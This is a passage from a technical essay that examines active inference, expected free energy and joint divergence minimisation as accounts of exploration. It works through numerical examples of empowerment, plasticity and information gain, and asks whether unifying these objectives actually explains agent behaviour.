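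The proof is short when the parameters are known. Let p(x, z, a) be the agent's belief about its plan and the consequences, and let m(x, z, a) be its model. Multiply the model by preferences τ(z) and by two epistemic priors, e(a) and e(z). The free energy is

F = KL[p(x, z, a) ‖ m(x, z, a)] − E[log τ(z)] − E[log e(a)] − E[log e(z)].

Now set log e(a) to the entropy of the hidden states under plan a, and log e(z) to minus the entropy of the inputs that state z produces. The last three terms become

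−E[log τ(z)] − H(z|a) + H(x|z) = E KL[p(z|a) ‖ τ(z)] + H(x|z),

which is risk plus ambiguity, the version of G with preferences about states. So

F = E[G(a)] + KL[p(x, z, a) ‖ m(x, z, a)].

If the agent's predictions follow its model, the remaining divergence only measures how far its choice of plans departs from its prior over them. The minimum then gives each plan a probability proportional to m(a) exp(−G(a)), the rule active inference agents already use.

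The epistemic priors favour plans that leave many states open and states that produce clear inputs. When parameters are unknown, a further prior favours inputs that would change the agent's beliefs about them. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) summarises the strategy as "keep the objective and change the model" and extends it to agents that learn three groups of parameters. Variational free energy also rewards random actions, because the entropy of the agent's beliefs includes the entropy of its actions, so the paper adds a planning correction that cancels this reward.

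The result is useful for building agents, since a designer can use the same inference method for planning and perception. It is weaker as an explanation of why agents should explore. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, but the epistemic priors depend on the beliefs that inference is adjusting. A designer could also insert any other score S(a) by adding a prior proportional to exp(−S(a)). The theorem therefore shows that free energy minimisation can accommodate G, but the choice of those priors needs a separate justification.

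### Three differences from the joint divergence

Hafner and colleagues present divergence minimisation as a development of active inference that overcomes some of its limitations, and they list three differences.

They first argue that the joint divergence equals expected free energy minus the entropy of the inputs, H(x), so only an agent that minimizes the divergence tries to match its target distribution. They accept that information gain keeps both this agent and the active inference agent exploring while there is still something to learn, so the active inference agent would settle on the single most probable input only after it had learned everything.

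The formula that Hafner and colleagues label expected free energy, however, is E[−log τ(x|z)] + E KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z)]. This is the free energy of the future, which penalizes the belief update. The usual G already subtracts the informative part of the input entropy, so it differs from the joint divergence only by the noise, H(x|z, a). For action 1 at the lever, the joint divergence is zero whether it is calculated from the free energy of the future (0.811 − 0.811) or from G (0.5 − 0.5). If the hidden state and the plan together determine every input, G and the joint divergence are the same. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Hafner and colleagues suggest, and is only about whether noise should count in a plan's favour.

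They add that one could recover their version of expected free energy from the joint divergence by putting the actual entropy of the inputs into the target. This change resembles the epistemic priors because the target would then depend on what the agent does.

Another difference is that in active inference, information gain affects which plan the agent follows but not how it represents the world. The agent first computes expected free energy, G, to obtain a prior over plans, then adjusts its beliefs and actions to lower ordinary free energy. Under the joint divergence, representations also develop to support later exploration. For example, a robot with little memory might keep a record of which doors it had tried because this would help it find out more later, even if the record did not help explain the current camera image. The new derivations weaken this contrast by putting G into a free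 energy that the agent minimises over all its beliefs at once.

The last difference is computational. Typical active inference programs compute G for every available plan and convert the scores into probabilities. With four actions available at each of ten steps, there are 1,048,576 plans. Minimizing the joint divergence trains a policy directly, as deep reinforcement learning does, without enumerating plans. G can also serve as an objective for a learned policy, so the enumeration is a limitation of the programs rather than of G.

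### Replacing it with a constrained divergence

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, goes further and removes expected free energy. He adopts the joint divergence for an agent whose world is a hidden Markov model. In this model, the probabilities of each hidden state depend only on the previous state, and each state produces an input. The agent approximates the model with a simpler distribution, in which past inputs must take their observed values and future inputs must depend on hidden states exactly as they do in the model.

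With p for the approximation and τ for the hidden Markov model, the part of the divergence that concerns the future is

KL[p(x⁺, z⁺) ‖ τ(x⁺, z⁺)] = KL[p(z⁺) ‖ τ(z⁺)] + E KL[p(x⁺|z⁺) ‖ τ(x⁺|z⁺)].

The constraint on future inputs makes the last term zero, leaving a divergence between two distributions over hidden states, which Kenny writes as KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)). The part about the past is ordinary variational free energy. As inputs arrive, terms move from one part to the other, but the objective stays the same.

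The future part no longer mentions inputs, so it is natural to ask what has happened to exploration. Kenny follows Hafner and colleagues in regrouping the terms and obtains, for future inputs and states,

KL[p(z) ‖ τ(z)] ≥ E KL[p(x|z) ‖ τ(x)] − I(x; z).

The right-hand side is the free energy of the expected future. Information gain has a minus sign there, so Kenny expects that lowering the divergence will tend to increase information gain, but he states that it is "not guaranteed to do so". One reason is that the relation is an inequality, so the left side can fall while the right stays the same. The other is that both terms on the right depend on the same distribution, so the agent can sometimes lower the first by accepting less information gain. He argues that an agent must seek information if it is too uncertain about its present state to steer towards preferred inputs.

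When the agent can control where it ends up, the divergence may not reward information. Suppose an agent can enter a lit room or a dark one, each containing a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails, and its target gives the two rooms equal probability. The divergence is 1 bit for either plan, although the agent would gain 1 bit of information by seeing the coin in the lit room and none in the dark room. If the target favoured the dark room even slightly, the agent would go there and gain no information.

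Kenny also examines how other authors derive G from the expected value of variational free energy. He finds two approximations. One treats the agent's belief about hidden states as unaffected by future inputs, so that p(z|x) = p(z). The other replaces the model with p(z|x) τ(x). Taken together, they make inputs and hidden states independent, in which case the information gain in the final formula would have to be zero. Without either approximation, he obtains

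expected variational free energy = KL[p(z) ‖ τ(z)] + H(x).

This is again the free energy of the future, which Kenny and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* agree is a literal expectation of variational free energy and is not the expected free energy G. Their objection shows that G can't be derived this way, but someone can still adopt G as a definition, on the grounds that it combines goals and curiosity sensibly.

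Kenny prefers a divergence partly for an algorithmic reason. The standard method for fitting the approximation adjusts one factor at a time, and each adjustment is guaranteed not to raise the divergence. No version of expected free energy has that guarantee. The entropy term that separates his objective from the literal expectation might also discourage overconfident predictions, though he says only experiments can show whether this helps.

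To plan, the agent compares the hidden states it predicts under each plan with the states it prefers. Kenny also suggests reversing the divergence, which takes less computation, but the reversed divergence is infinite for any plan that can never reach one of the preferred states. To avoid listing plans, he proposes treating the sequence of actions as another hidden process, so that the search grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. The preferences then come from the model's own long-run behaviour, and a designer who wants particular preferences has to train the model on suitable data. None of these schemes penalizes a plan for ambiguity. A foggy room with random inputs would score as well as a clear one if the agent's target made the two equally likely.

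### Empowerment without a term of its own

The dispute so far has been about information gain, but Wilson and colleagues argue that an agent minimising expected free energy also gains empowerment, so a designer need not add it as an objective. By exploring, the agent forms accurate beliefs, so it knows which action will bring about which result.

The argument is about "subjective potential empowerment". "Potential" means that it is the channel capacity, not the realised quantity, and "subjective" means that the channel is the one the agent believes in. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of the results. The agent that does not know how its light switch is wired has 1 bit of objective empowerment over the light but no subjective empowerment.

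The core of the argument is sound. Mutual information is a convex function of the channel, so the capacity of an average of several channels is never more than the average of their capacities. If an agent learns which channel it faces, without changing anything else, its subjective potential empowerment will therefore rise or stay the same on average, though it can fall in a particular case. At the lever that may have jammed, the agent's empowerment starts at 0.145 bits. If it takes action 1 once, there is a one in four chance that it sees outcome 1, which proves that the lever works and raises its empowerment to 0.322 bits. Otherwise, the agent learns that it probably has less influence than it thought, and its empowerment falls to 0.094 bits. The average is 0.151 bits, slightly higher than at the start.

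Wilson and colleagues illustrate the claim with a small maze that has cheese in one arm, a shock in the other and a cue that reveals which is which. Visiting the cue raises subjective potential empowerment from 1 bit to 1.585. They make several assumptions:

- The agent looks only one step ahead.
- Its beliefs about the results of its actions match the true probabilities from the start.
- It likes cheese and dislikes shocks. They acknowledge that an agent with different preferences, or one that makes errors of inference, could lower its empowerment instead.
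- The hidden states make the cue the only source of information. Entering an arm counts as 0 bits, although an agent that finds cheese there has also learned where the cheese was.

Even in this maze, the rise in empowerment does not last. After visiting the cue, the agent goes to the cheese in an arm it cannot leave, where its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would not enter that arm.

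Minimising expected free energy also does not always lead to exploration. With preferences of three to one at the lever, the agent favours action 0, which changes neither its beliefs nor its empowerment. The argument holds only if the value of the information outweighs that of the outcomes the agent would give up for it.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes a similar claim about universal agents, which are theoretical agents that learn and plan in any computable environment. It builds on Self-AIXI, a universal agent that predicts its own actions. *Variational empowerment* usually refers to estimates based on the information bound, so a result about it would not necessarily apply to the channel capacity that Wilson and colleagues use.

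The claim that empowerment needs no term of its own is least convincing when the agent has nothing left to learn. On the open grid with the box, an agent has more empowerment near the box because it can push the box. If the agent already knows the grid and has no preference between its inputs, every plan has the same expected free energy, so it has no reason to go near the box. An agent that valued empowerment would go straight there.

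## Whether information gain and empowerment survive in the total

Hafner and colleagues conclude from their decomposition that, if the target is expressive, minimising the joint divergence increases the mutual information between inputs and latents. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* splits the same divergence into three parts and likewise concludes that minimising it requires maximising information. Both conclusions rely on information entering the sum with a minus sign, but increasing it is only guaranteed to lower the sum if the other terms stay fixed. For example, 5 can be written as (5 + y) − y, where the −y seems to reward a larger y even though the total is always 5.

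### The cancellation

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the joint divergence is also the mismatch between actual and preferred inputs plus the average gap between p(z|x) and τ(z|x). When the latents are the agent's actions a, that gap is the error of the reverse predictor. Suppose the predictor has learned the true odds of each action given the inputs, so that its error is zero and the information bound equals the mutual information. Setting the chain rule equal to the decomposition with input preferences gives

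E KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)] − I(x; a) = KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)].

The control term on the left therefore equals the mismatch in inputs plus the mutual information, and the empowerment term subtracts that same mutual information. Only the mismatch in inputs remains, and actions don't appear in it. The control term includes the mutual information because it compares the target with the results of each action separately. If actions have different results, each one produces a narrow distribution of inputs, which is far from a broad target even when the actions together cover it perfectly.

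Hafner and colleagues mention the chain rule in passing, and *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* writes it out, but neither paper applies it to the empowerment term or gives a numerical example. The calculations below apply the published formulas to the lever and a few similar devices.

If the target makes the lever's two outcomes equally likely, action 1 matches it and action 0 diverges from it by 1 bit. The control term is therefore 1 − θ, where θ is again the probability of action 1. Subtracting the mutual information, h(θ/2) − θ, leaves a total of 1 − h(θ/2).

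| θ | Control term | Realised empowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.269 | 0.531 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to take action 1 every time, which leaves the agent with no realised empowerment. Compared with θ = 0.4, where realised empowerment is greatest, θ = 1 gives 0.322 fewer bits of information but lowers the control term by 0.6 bits.

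For example, one light might go on or off by a hidden coin toss, whatever the agent does, while another follows a switch that the agent sets at random. The control term and the information are both zero for the first light and both 1 bit for the second. The total is zero in either case, so an agent that minimises the joint divergence has no reason to prefer the light it controls.

In skill discovery, the information about skills cancels in the same way when the predictor is exact. This leaves the mismatch in inputs plus a penalty for how far the actions, given the skill and the inputs, depart from the action prior. Suppose the lever's outcomes are equally likely under the target and its actions are equally likely under the prior. An agent that has one skill for each action and picks between them with equal probability has a total of 1.189 bits, while an agent whose only skill is to choose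 an action by tossing a coin has a total of 0.5 bits.

### Worlds with little noise

The total still rewards influence after the cancellation, because it rewards the entropy of the inputs, which is the sum of their information about actions and their noise. An extra bit of influence lowers the total by one bit if the noise and the cost of the outcomes stay the same, but an extra bit of noise lowers it by just as much.

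Without noise, the two aims agree. If action 1 at the lever always gave outcome 1, the realised empowerment would be h(θ) and the total would be 1 − h(θ). At θ = 0.5, empowerment is largest and the total is smallest, and the agent achieves the full capacity of 1 bit. The information term is then a real reward with a weight of one, but preferences still limit how much influence the agent exerts. With a target of three to one for outcome 0, the agent would take action 1 a quarter of the time and realise 0.811 bits.

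The aims also agree if every action is equally noisy and the target is uniform. Suppose the lever is changed so that each action gives the wrong outcome one time in ten. The noise is then h(0.1) = 0.469 bits whatever the agent does, so the agent can add variety only through influence. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin brings the total to zero and achieves the capacity, 0.531 bits. The aims disagree at the original lever because one action is noisier than the other, so the agent can get variety without influence.

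This is the best reply on behalf of empowerment, and it holds in many environments. Every move has one definite result in the open grid where researchers first calculated empowerment, and the same is almost true for a robot arm in a tidy laboratory. The reply fails wherever some sources of variety are random and the agent controls others, which includes most places with weather, traffic or other agents.

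### Attraction to noise

The same arithmetic can draw an agent toward places where it has no influence. Imagine two rooms, each a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges join, so that nothing blocks a move. In the orderly room, the agent steps up, down, left or right. In the noisy room, every action drops it on one of the 16 squares at random. The target makes all squares equally likely at every step. For an agent that chooses its moves at random, the terms in bits per step are:

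| Room | Control term | Realised empowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(If the agent can sense which room it is in, the choice of room also affects the total, but the effect is the same for both rooms when the target treats them alike.) The orderly room is better by realised empowerment alone, but the agent should choose the noisy room to do best on the total. No policy in the orderly room can match the noisy room's total, because four possible moves never produce more than 2 bits of variety per step.

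Hafner and colleagues, however, expect an agent to avoid inputs that are inherently unpredictable given its model class, the range of patterns its model can learn. A target that treats every sequence of squares alike hardly models anything, so a fair test of this claim needs a better target. Suppose first that the target is an accurate model of both rooms. In the noisy room it gives each square a probability of 1/16, so the surprise is 4 bits per step, and the entropy of the inputs is also 4 bits. In the orderly room both figures are 2 bits. The total is now zero in each room, so the agent is no longer attracted to noise, but it is indifferent between having influence and having none.

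A more restricted model does better. If the target assigns probability 15/16 to a move to one of the four adjacent squares and spreads the remaining 1/16 over the other 12 squares, no such model can describe the noisy room. The total there rises to 2.21 bits per step, compared with 0.09 in the orderly room, so the agent now avoids the noise by a wide margin.

A limit on what the model can represent can therefore protect an agent from noise. But the limit makes the agent prefer inputs that suit the model, which matches a preference for influence only in some worlds. If a conveyor belt carried the agent to a random adjacent square at every step, the total would again be 0.09 bits, even though the agent couldn't control where it went.

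### A predictor that is still learning

The cancellation assumed an exact reverse predictor, but no trained network is exact. While the predictor still makes errors, they add to the total, and the agent can reduce them by choosing actions the predictor can recognise. The information term can therefore still have some effect.

For the lever with an even target and the rough predictor, which gives action 1 probability 1 after outcome 1 but even odds after outcome 0, the total is 2 − 1.5θ − h(θ). An agent that always took action 1 would have a total of 0.5 bits, because the predictor would give that action only even odds whenever outcome 0 occurred. The total is lowest at θ = 0.74, where it is 0.063 bits and the realised empowerment is 0.211 bits. Minimising the divergence with this predictor therefore keeps two thirds of the influence the lever allows.

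Now let the predictor learn. It adjusts to the new policy, the agent finds the best policy against the adjusted predictor, and so on. After the second round θ is 0.79. After ten it is 0.92, with a realised empowerment of 0.077 bits, and it creeps on toward 1. Hafner and colleagues expect an agent to become better at maximising mutual information as its target comes to capture how inputs and latents are related. At this lever the reverse happens, since the reward for being recognisable fades as the predictor improves. (A predictor that never changed would hold the agent at 0.74, but the designer's choice of predictor would then be doing the work.)

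An imperfect predictor can preserve some of the agent's influence or eliminate all of it, depending on its errors. If the predictor starts out certain that outcome 0 means action 0, any use of action 1 makes the divergence infinite, so the agent always takes action 0. Its experience then never contradicts the predictor, so neither the agent nor the predictor changes, and the total stays at 1 bit when it could be zero.

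### Sampling future inputs for information gain

When the latent is a hidden quantity w, such as whether a hypothesis is true, even the sign of the information term depends on how one averages over future inputs.

Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis even odds and can run a test that returns the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. The target is a correct model of the test. The term to evaluate is

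E[log₂ τ(w|x) − log₂ p(w)],

which measures how much probability the updated belief gives to w compared with the present belief. If the verdict x agrees with w, the bracket is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. If it disagrees, the bracket is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits.

The average depends on how often they agree. If one draws the verdict jointly with the hypothesis, they agree nine times in ten, and the term is 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. This is Lindley's information gain. But the distribution that Hafner and colleagues write for model parameters, read literally, makes the verdict independent of w, so the two agree only half the time. The term becomes 0.424 − 1.161 = −0.737 bits. Better tests make the literal version worse:

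| Reliability of the test | Term with joint sampling | Term with independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.029 | −0.029 |
| 90% | 0.531 | −0.737 |
| 99% | 0.919 | −2.329 |

An agent that maximised the right-hand column would choose the useless test.

The literal reading is an easy mistake to make, because the agent's present belief doesn't affect the world that produces the inputs. The figure of −0.737 bits is the average change in the log probability of the truth for an agent that treats a test as 90 per cent accurate when the verdict is really a coin toss. Planning with independent draws means assuming that every test will mislead the agent in this way.

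To fix this, the agent can plan with values of w drawn from its belief and with the inputs its model predicts for each value. The term is then positive whenever the model predicts that a test will be informative. Kenny builds this kind of sampling into his constraint on future inputs, but concedes that a lower divergence does not necessarily bring more information gain.

The actual distribution was supposed to describe what really happens, but after the repair its future part is the agent's forecast. If the test is 60 per cent reliable and the agent believes it is 90 per cent reliable, the agent expects to gain 0.531 bits, but the log probability it assigns to the truth will fall by 0.420 bits on average.

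The cancellation occurs even when the forecast is accurate. If the target makes the two verdicts equally likely, the control term for the 90 per cent test is 0.531 bits, which equals the information gain, so the total is zero. The total is also zero if the agent skips the test and tosses a coin unrelated to the hypothesis. An agent that minimises the joint divergence with exact beliefs therefore has no reason to prefer the test. Expected free energy, by contrast, penalises ambiguity and is lower for the test (0.469 bits) than for the coin (1 bit).

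Without noise, information gain survives in the total, as empowerment did. If the test is perfectly reliable, the agent is uncertain about the verdict only because it doesn't know w. Running the test has a total of zero, while an action whose result the agent already knows has a total of 1 bit, so the agent runs the test. Once it has the answer, repeating the test offers no variety, and the agent loses interest in it.

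This matters for deterministic worlds, where Hafner and colleagues rely on information gain to keep a surprise-minimising agent from settling somewhere dull. If the entropy of the inputs is constant there, as they say, and the agent's inference is exact, the total is surprise minus a constant, so the agent only minimises surprise. Information gain does prevent the problem if the entropy is that of the agent's forecast. In a deterministic world with unknown rules, that forecast contains uncertainty that the agent can remove by observing, and minimising the divergence favours plans whose results the agent cannot yet predict.

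### Influence and responsiveness

Mutual information between whole sequences of actions and inputs includes influence in both directions, as in the example of the robot that waved left for red cards and right for black ones. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, and its realised empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations. Plasticity is zero for an agent that always behaves the same way or follows a fixed schedule.

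The mirror in the title refers to the symmetry between agent and environment. An agent maps histories to actions and an environment maps histories to observations, so swapping actions and observations turns one into the other. An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's play on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

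Abel and colleagues also extend a conservation law from the theory of communication with feedback. Over any two stretches of time, the mutual information between actions and observations, given what came before, equals the sum of the two directed quantities. The generalized empowerment of Hafner and colleagues, taken over complete sequences, is therefore empowerment plus plasticity, and all 10 bits in the card example were plasticity.

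This sheds some light on the total. With an exact predictor, the entropy of the inputs splits into the agent's directed influence and the environment's noise, so

KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] = −E[log τ(x)] − realised empowerment − noise.

Plasticity cancels out of the total. If all sequences of ten cards are equally likely under the target, the waving robot gains 10 bits on the information term and loses 10 bits on the control term, so it would have done equally well by keeping still. The generalized empowerment term does reward mere copying, as the complaint says, but the total does not.

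The conservation law implies that, over the same n steps, an agent's realised empowerment and plasticity cannot add up to more than n times the logarithm of the number of actions or of observations, whichever is smaller. (The printed formula counts one step too few, which would make the limit zero for a single step.) This is because each action can carry only a limited amount of information. An agent with two actions has at most 1 bit per step, and if 0.9 bits of that is determined by what it has seen, at most 0.1 bits are left to influence what comes next. Either quantity can reach the limit, but only when the other is zero.

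Abel and colleagues call this a tension that designers of agents have to manage, but it applies only when one measures both quantities over the same pair of intervals. They note that an agent could alternate between phases of influence and phases of responsiveness. The constraint is a ceiling on the sum of the two quantities, so an agent well below it can raise both at once. With 16 actions and 16 observations, the ceiling is 4 bits per step. It limits what the agent actually does and leaves its potential empowerment unaffected, so an agent that spends every action responding to its surroundings may still have plenty of influence available.

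The limit also does not force a trade-off between empowerment and information gain, because plasticity measures changes in behaviour and information gain measures changes in belief. An agent that presses the buttons of an unfamiliar machine at random and remembers the results has no plasticity, yet it learns a great deal and influences everything it sees. In a deterministic environment, plasticity is zero even for an agent that is learning its way around a maze, because its actions determine everything it observes. Abel and colleagues admit that this looks puzzling, and suggest a variant that measures the influence of observations on the agent's memory or internal state.

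They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each containing a light and a lever. In the first room, pulling the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light changes. In each later room a pull is more likely to take effect, and in the last it always changes the light. They describe the first room as best for plasticity and the last as best for empowerment. If the mouse can either pull or wait, and its target makes the light equally likely to be on or off, then waiting makes the total zero in every room, because the coin decides. The mouse therefore has no reason to prefer one room to another, and in every room but the first it has a reason not to pull. The last room is the lever of the running example, with pulling as action 0, and its capacity is 0.322 bits. In a room where a pull takes effect half the time, the capacity is about 0.05 bits.

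In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) set out to build agents that maximise plasticity. Their method scores each step by how much the new state reveals about the agent's next action, given the previous state and action, and adds the discounted value of the steps that follow. They tested it in a world with two states, one where the agent's action determines the next state and one where the action has no effect. The agent settled at about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

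That zero follows from the form of the solution, so it is not strong evidence of a tension. Lucas and Precup prove that their method can be restricted to deterministic policies. Under such a policy, each action is a fixed function of what the agent has already seen, so it adds no information about what comes next, and realised empowerment is zero in any world. The capacity of the controllable state is still 1 bit.

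Their other experiments show how an agent seeking plasticity behaves. On a five-lane road with random gusts of wind, steering into the edge was the least valuable move, because the wind has fewer places to push the agent there. In a larger grid, the agent had to choose between a bridge to a room where it could navigate freely and a bridge to one where every action moved it to a random square. It chose the random room. An agent minimising the joint divergence with an even target would make the same choice, but only for the variety. It could ignore every event in the room, whereas the plasticity seeker needs unpredictable events to respond to.

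## Whether the target explains the behaviour or restates it

An agent minimising the joint divergence with an even target goes to the noisy room, while one with a restricted world model stays away. This difference comes from the target, so an explanation of what the agent does depends on where its target came from. Hafner and colleagues concede that their framework can describe any system unless one restricts the targets. If a system's behaviour has settled down, one can set the target equal to the actual distribution, which makes the divergence zero, its lowest possible value.

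Suppose the wind bangs a loose shutter against the lever and pushes it into action 1 three times in ten. If the target gives action 1 a probability of 0.3 and matches how the lever works, the shutter minimises the divergence perfectly. We could have built a matching target for any other frequency in the same way, so the match is no evidence that the shutter has preferences or a model.

Hafner and colleagues count this generality as an advantage over expected utility, because every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a utility function that values all outcomes equally makes every system optimal. A target equal to the system's actual distribution is more specific, since no other distribution has zero divergence from it. But someone has to observe the system's behaviour before they can write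 down that target.

The stated aim of the work has also shifted. In the 2020 abstract, Hafner and colleagues introduce a "unified objective" and derive intrinsic motivations from "minimal assumptions". In the 2022 abstract, they introduce "an approach for categorizing" possible objectives, on a spectrum from narrow, task-specific rewards to general objectives that maximise information. The change is partly one of emphasis, because they had already described the work in a poster as a map of possible agent objectives, and they still say in the 2022 abstract that a single principle explains information gain, empowerment and skill discovery. However, generality is a virtue in a classification, which should have a place for every objective, including bad ones, while an explanation of why agents explore has to exclude the targets under which they would not explore.

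### One lever, many targets

A reverse predictor that never learns shows how much the target decides. After either outcome at the lever, let it treat the action with the same number as r times more probable than the other action. Call r the match odds, and let the target make the two outcomes equally likely. With any fixed target, the joint divergence over actions and outcomes is

KL[p(x, a) ‖ τ(x, a)] = Σ p(a) [log₂ p(a) + c(a)],

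where c(a) = Σ p(x|a) log₂ (p(x|a)/τ(x, a)).

The cost c(a) compares the results of an action with what the target pairs with that action, and it does not depend on how often the agent takes the action. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to 2 to the power −c(a). For this target,

c(0) = log₂(2(1 + r)/r) and c(1) = log₂((1 + r)/√r),

so the odds of action 1 against action 0 are 2 to √r, and

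θ = 1/(1 + √r/2).

| Match odds r | Best θ | Realised empowerment (bits) | Joint divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.252 | 0.415 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.322 | 0.415 |
| 99 | 0.17 | 0.248 | 0.750 |

When r is 1, the predictor gives even odds whatever the outcome, so the target is factorised and the objective penalises mutual information. The agent still realises 0.252 bits. When r is 9, the agent chooses exactly the mixture of actions that achieves the lever's capacity, and an observer could easily mistake it for one built to maximise empowerment. When r is 99, the target ties actions to outcomes much more tightly, but the agent has slightly less influence than when r is 1. It avoids action 1 because that action leads to outcome 0 half the time, and the predictor then gives action 1 a probability of 1 in 100.

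So a target that represents more dependence does not always produce more influence. The size of the divergence also does not indicate how much influence the agent has, since the first two rows have the same total.

Solving the formula for r gives r = 4((1 − θ)/θ)². Every policy that mixes the two actions is therefore optimal for some match odds. Watching one agent at one lever can't refute the claim that it minimises a divergence of this kind, unless it never uses one of the actions.

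### Targets that move with the agent

When only the reverse predictor was learned, the agent drifted toward always taking action 1 because the preferences over outcomes stayed even. If those preferences are also learned, the target can change to match the behaviour exactly, making the divergence zero for every θ. For example, an agent that has always taken action 0 would learn a target that says it should always take action 0.

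One proposal is that expressive world models could make task rewards optional. Such a model learns from inputs selected by the agent's own behaviour, and a more flexible model can fit more kinds of behaviour. Keeping the agent's habits from becoming the target therefore requires something else, such as a prior, a limit on what the model can represent, or data the agent did not choose.

Hafner and colleagues also allow targets that contain the agent's own distribution. This is how ordinary reward maximisation enters the framework. With r(x) now standing for the reward and not for the match odds, the target is

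τ(x) = exp(r(x)) p(x).

The distribution p(x) appears in both the actual and the target distribution and cancels, leaving −E[r(x)]. Minimising that is the same as maximising expected reward. But exp(r(x)) p(x) does not usually sum to one, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, which is E[exp(r(x))], gives

KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] = ln E[exp(r(x))] − E[r(x)].

The normalising constant here changes with the agent's behaviour, so including it changes the objective, whereas with a fixed target one can ignore it. The normalised divergence is zero whenever the reward is constant, however low it is. For small rewards, the divergence is roughly half the variance of the reward, so an agent minimising it would mostly be trying to make its rewards predictable.

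Suppose outcome 1 has a reward of ln 3 and outcome 0 has none. An agent that always takes action 1 receives an average reward of 0.549 nats and has a normalised divergence of ln 2 − 0.549 = 0.144 nats. An agent that always takes action 0 receives no reward and has a divergence of zero, so minimising the normalised divergence selects action 0. The derivation of expected reward therefore works only if the target is unnormalised.

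Like the epistemic priors, an unnormalised target that contains p allows any score S of the agent's behaviour to be written as a divergence. The target p(x) exp(−S) gives a divergence of exactly S, but the divergence becomes zero when the target is normalised. Describing an objective as a joint divergence with such a target therefore adds nothing to stating the objective. The same caution applies to recovering expected free energy by putting the actual entropy of the inputs into the target.

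### Keeping the machinery and choosing the motive

If the target can encode almost any motive, a designer may prefer to state the motive separately. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl et al., 2018) takes this pluralist position, arguing that active inference ties together four things a designer could choose independently: how the agent infers, whether it approximates that inference, what it values, and how it turns values into actions.

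In Biehl and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent uses its experience so far to form beliefs about each sequence of actions it might take. These beliefs are a probability distribution over the inputs, environmental states and model parameters that would go with that sequence. An intrinsic motivation is a function that uses these beliefs to assign a value to each sequence. Expected free energy, empowerment and predictive information (the information that earlier inputs carry about later ones) are all such functions. A selection rule then uses the values to choose a sequence, for example by taking the best one or by drawing one at random with better sequences more likely. Biehl and colleagues find that the formula for expected free energy uses expressions similar or identical to those in other motivations, and they see no reason in principle why active inference should work only with expected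 free energy.

In the example of the lever that may have jammed, the same beliefs lead to different choices depending on the objective. Minimizing expected free energy, with outcome 0 preferred three to one, selects action 0, while maximizing information gain or subjective potential empowerment selects action 1. Over two moves, maximizing predictive information selects action 1 twice, because the first outcome then carries 0.074 bits about the second, compared with zero for every other pair of actions.

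The inference is the same in all four cases, so a difference in behaviour would be evidence about the motive.

Building a new motivation into the agent's model and approximating the posterior in the usual way comes close to the original active inference but does not reproduce it, so Biehl and colleagues have to add a further step. They also leave open whether an agent with a different motivation would keep the biological plausibility that active inference claims. Someone who thinks expected free energy follows from the physics of living things would object that replacing it removes the reason for the theory. That objection depends on the derivations of expected free energy, which are disputed.

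A defender of the joint divergence can answer that pluralism leaves even more undecided, since a pluralist may combine curiosity, influence and reward in any proportions. Choosing a target fixes those proportions. In skill discovery, for example, the action complexity term has a weight of one, and a designer who wants less of it has to depart from the derivation. This constraint is modest, though, because the designer can often get the desired behaviour by choosing a different target.

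The two positions may also be compatible. Miłkowski and Hohol (2021), in *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, argue that unification can come from joint effort and a division of explanatory labour, as well as from reducing everything to one theory. A common set of beliefs with interchangeable motives would be unified in the first, looser sense.

### Does unifying explain?

Philosophers have argued about a similar question in cognitive science, mostly over Bayesian models of the mind and predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory inputs and work to reduce the errors. Predictive processing is closely related to active inference, but it involves claims about the brain that the joint divergence does not, so criticisms of predictive processing apply to the joint divergence only by analogy.

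The philosopher Philip Kitcher held in 1989 that explanation is unification. *Unification by Fiat* (Litwin and Miłkowski, 2020) summarises his view as saying that a unifying theory explains the widest range of phenomena with the fewest patterns of explanation. The joint divergence seems to do well by this standard, because one recipe yields many objectives. But if we only counted patterns, the description of the shutter would do even better, because it covers everything with one pattern. The standard also needs some requirement that the pattern not fit just anything.

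Litwin and Miłkowski add two requirements to Kitcher's generality and simplicity. A unified theory should be systematic, with a body of principles that governs its whole domain, and homogeneous, meaning more than a conjunction of unrelated parts. Their test for homogeneity, taken from Ioannis Votsis, is that a theory is "monstrous" if it has parts that no single fact could disconfirm together. Whether the objectives derived from the joint divergence pass this test depends largely on whether they share a target. If each one has its own latents and its own target, a failure of skill discovery is no evidence against information gain. But when one target covers a robot's world model, skills and rewards, evidence that the robot had a different target would undermine all the terms at once.

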